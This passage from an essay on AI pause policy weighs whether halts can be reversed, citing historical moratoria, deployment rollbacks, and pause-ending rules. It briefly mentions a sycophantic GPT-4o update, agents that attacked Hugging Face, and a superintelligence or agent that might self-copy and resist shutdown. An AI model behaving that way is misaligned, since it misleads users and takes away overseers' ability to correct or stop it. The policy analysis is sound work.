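| Golden Rice | 2000 to 2021 (21 years), and again from 2024 | Technical problems, slow licensing and opposition | A permit in the Philippines, which a court later revoked |
| New nuclear reactors in the US | 1978 to 2012 (34 years) | High costs, weak demand and then an accident | Federal support and a licence for two reactors |
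| Supersonic flight over US land | From 1973 (52 years until the order to repeal) | Sonic booms | A presidential order in 2025 to repeal the ban |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best precedent for Grace's view. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium would last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had procedures for containing them. Many scientists protested, but all complied.

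According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg's group asked for a ban on only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. After the conference at Asilomar in California, research resumed under rules that the US government formally adopted in 1976 and later relaxed. The ban didn't deter investors either. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, opened in 1976.

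Gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them deadlier or more infectious, stopped for much longer. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. Later, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS for more than three years while it developed a new policy. Both pauses ended, though later than many researchers had hoped. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, so a restart can be temporary too.

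Grace says people won't forget a technology that is good enough. Nobody forgot Golden Rice, but it took 21 years to go from publication to a permit for farmers. Breeders had trouble producing a variety that grew well, and the wider dispute over modified crops added to the delay. The children who would have benefited had little influence over regulators or courts.

Nuclear power fits wolajacy's argument best. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. By the time regulators licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, the country had lost many of its experienced builders and suppliers. The reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Japan shut all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of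 2011, but kept many intact and began restarting them under new safety rules in 2015.

The ban on supersonic civil flight over land lasted partly because regulators limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer couldn't escape it by building a quieter aeroplane.

The two shortest halts covered only some experiments. Their organisers made clear at the start what had to happen before work could resume, and somebody had the authority to decide whether it had happened. The scientists were few, well organised and keen to start again, and their laboratories stayed open for other work. None of the three slower cases had all of these features.

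An AI pause would have some of the features that make a delay easier to undo. The leading companies are few, rich and eager to continue, and they could keep selling their existing models. But a pause would stop their main research, and nobody has agreed on how safe is safe enough.

We can't tell from five cases how often halted technologies come back. Two quick restarts out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if we had chosen the cases at random. We didn't, since people mostly argue about halts they regret or admire. A different list might include human reproductive cloning, which many countries have banned and few people want to revive.

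### Which AI decisions people can reverse

AI companies can release a model in many ways, and some are much easier to reverse than others. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, is the easiest to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users complained, and three days after completing the release the company began to restore the previous version. OpenAI couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice, but the restoration took only about a day.

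Even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw once people are attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

A developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and altering the model. The developer can still publish a warning or a better model. Limiting who receives the weights may not stop them from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anybody to download.

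Economic dependence has no such technical barrier, but reversing it may still cost too much. Suppose a country uses an AI system that brings benefits of 1 a year, then discovers that it also causes harm of 2 a year. Removing it would cost 10, because firms would have to hire and train people for jobs that no longer exist. A government that looked five years ahead would keep the system, since removal would avoid a net loss of only 5, even though it would not have adopted the system had it known about the harm. Companies could lower the cost of removal by keeping some trained staff and older equipment, though competition discourages this.

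Losing control of a superintelligence could be permanent, because the system might prevent people from switching it off. But people can also lose control only partly or briefly, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whether a more serious escape would be permanent depends on whether the system could copy itself, obtain computers and money, and resist attempts to remove it.

Developers can therefore correct most mistakes with the AI products in use today, but not the kind of mistake Grace fears. A pause of any length leaves people alive to end it, unless another disaster kills them first or the authority enforcing the pause becomes too powerful to challenge.

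### Training, internal use or release

Waiting until public release to decide may be too late. After training a model, a developer can still delete it, although this won't remove stolen copies or the knowledge of how to build another. Once employees use the model inside the company, it can cause harm directly, as OpenAI's agents did. It may also help design the next model and could pass on any hidden fault, in which case deleting the original would no longer solve the problem.

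Amodei's proposed speed limit, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, applies to this stage. A company that built a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial release, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

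Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has delayed a training run.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The table gives his median estimates, which he says are highly uncertain. Its waiting periods apply to every improvement in a company's models.

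| Measure | Delay to AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days if other research continued, though Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. A company can therefore announce a pause in training that barely slows its progress. Limits on internal use gain more time in these estimates, and they apply before a model can influence its successors. They are also easy to reverse, since a company can use the model once a 14-day wait ends. But outsiders can't easily see what a company does with its own models, so such limits depend on inspectors with good access.

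### What would shift the balance

Small pauses would be better evidence of whether AI development could restart than the history of supersonic aircraft is. Wolajacy's prediction would look much weaker if several companies stopped training new models for three months and then resumed with their staff and funding intact, and much stronger if investors left during the pause and stayed away. Even a successful three-month pause would be weak evidence about a ten-year one, during which researchers might find other careers and suppliers might close.

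Developers could also practise withdrawing their systems, measuring how long it takes to shut down a widely used model and how well hospitals, banks and other customers manage without it. If customers coped less well each year, release would be getting harder to undo, even if the models were no more dangerous. Researchers could test, in isolated computer networks, whether an agent can keep copies of itself running while people try to remove them.

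People could also make a pause easier to end by having it expire unless legislators vote to renew it. Suppose legislators review a pause every two years, and at each review there is a 20% chance they vote to continue it, a 20% chance they vote to end it, and a 60% chance they fail to agree. A pause that continues by default would have a 33% chance of still being in force after five reviews, compared with 0.03% for one that ends by default.

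Ending a pause by default is dangerous if the technology is still unsafe. In the earlier example of a developer who can wait and learn, a delayed release gains 9 if the technology is good and loses 30 if it is bad. Suppose the pause has an even chance of revealing which it is. The table compares two kinds of pause. The first ends on a fixed date, after which the developer releases the technology unless it has proved bad. The second ends only when the technology has proved good.

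| Chance that the technology is bad | Pause ends on a fixed date | Pause ends only on proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 4.05 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 2.7 |

Ending the pause on a fixed date is better if the chance that the technology is bad is below about 23%, and requiring proof is better if the chance is higher. Two people who both support a pause may therefore disagree about how to end it. Requiring proof also works badly if proof is impossible to obtain, which is a serious possibility if Irving is right that the answers will come too late.

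Some recent proposals avoid this difficulty by tying the end of a pause to what rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one leading company should stop training more capable models and resume if its rivals don't follow. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a common definition, and could tighten the definition as others joined. Its researchers would move to safety work or products instead of losing their jobs, which would avoid the loss of skilled workers that the American nuclear industry suffered.

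Irving is replying to Alexander, who fears that if the companies most concerned about safety stop for good, less careful ones will take the lead. If a global pause proves impossible, Alexander would prefer the careful companies to pause together near the end, using a lead of perhaps two or six months for safety research before a rival overtakes them. Irving accepts that a conditional pause may be no easier to agree on than an ordinary one. A company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

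Lifland proposes something similar for countries. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Under these rules, a pause is unlikely to last forever, but it may end while the technology is still dangerous, because a rival's progress is not evidence of whether superintelligence is safe. Berg's moratorium depended on an assessment of the hazard itself. Negotiators could combine the two conditions by requiring safety checks as long as rivals also observe the pause.

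Such terms can change whether a pause is better than launching immediately. In the 1-10-0 example, a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but has a 20% chance of becoming permanent is worth 7.4 on the linear scale, less than the 8 from launching immediately. If clear conditions for ending the pause reduced the chance of permanence to 5%, it would be worth 8.6. But if those conditions ended the pause so early that safety work had cut the risk only to 17%, it would be worth about 7.9, slightly less than launching immediately.
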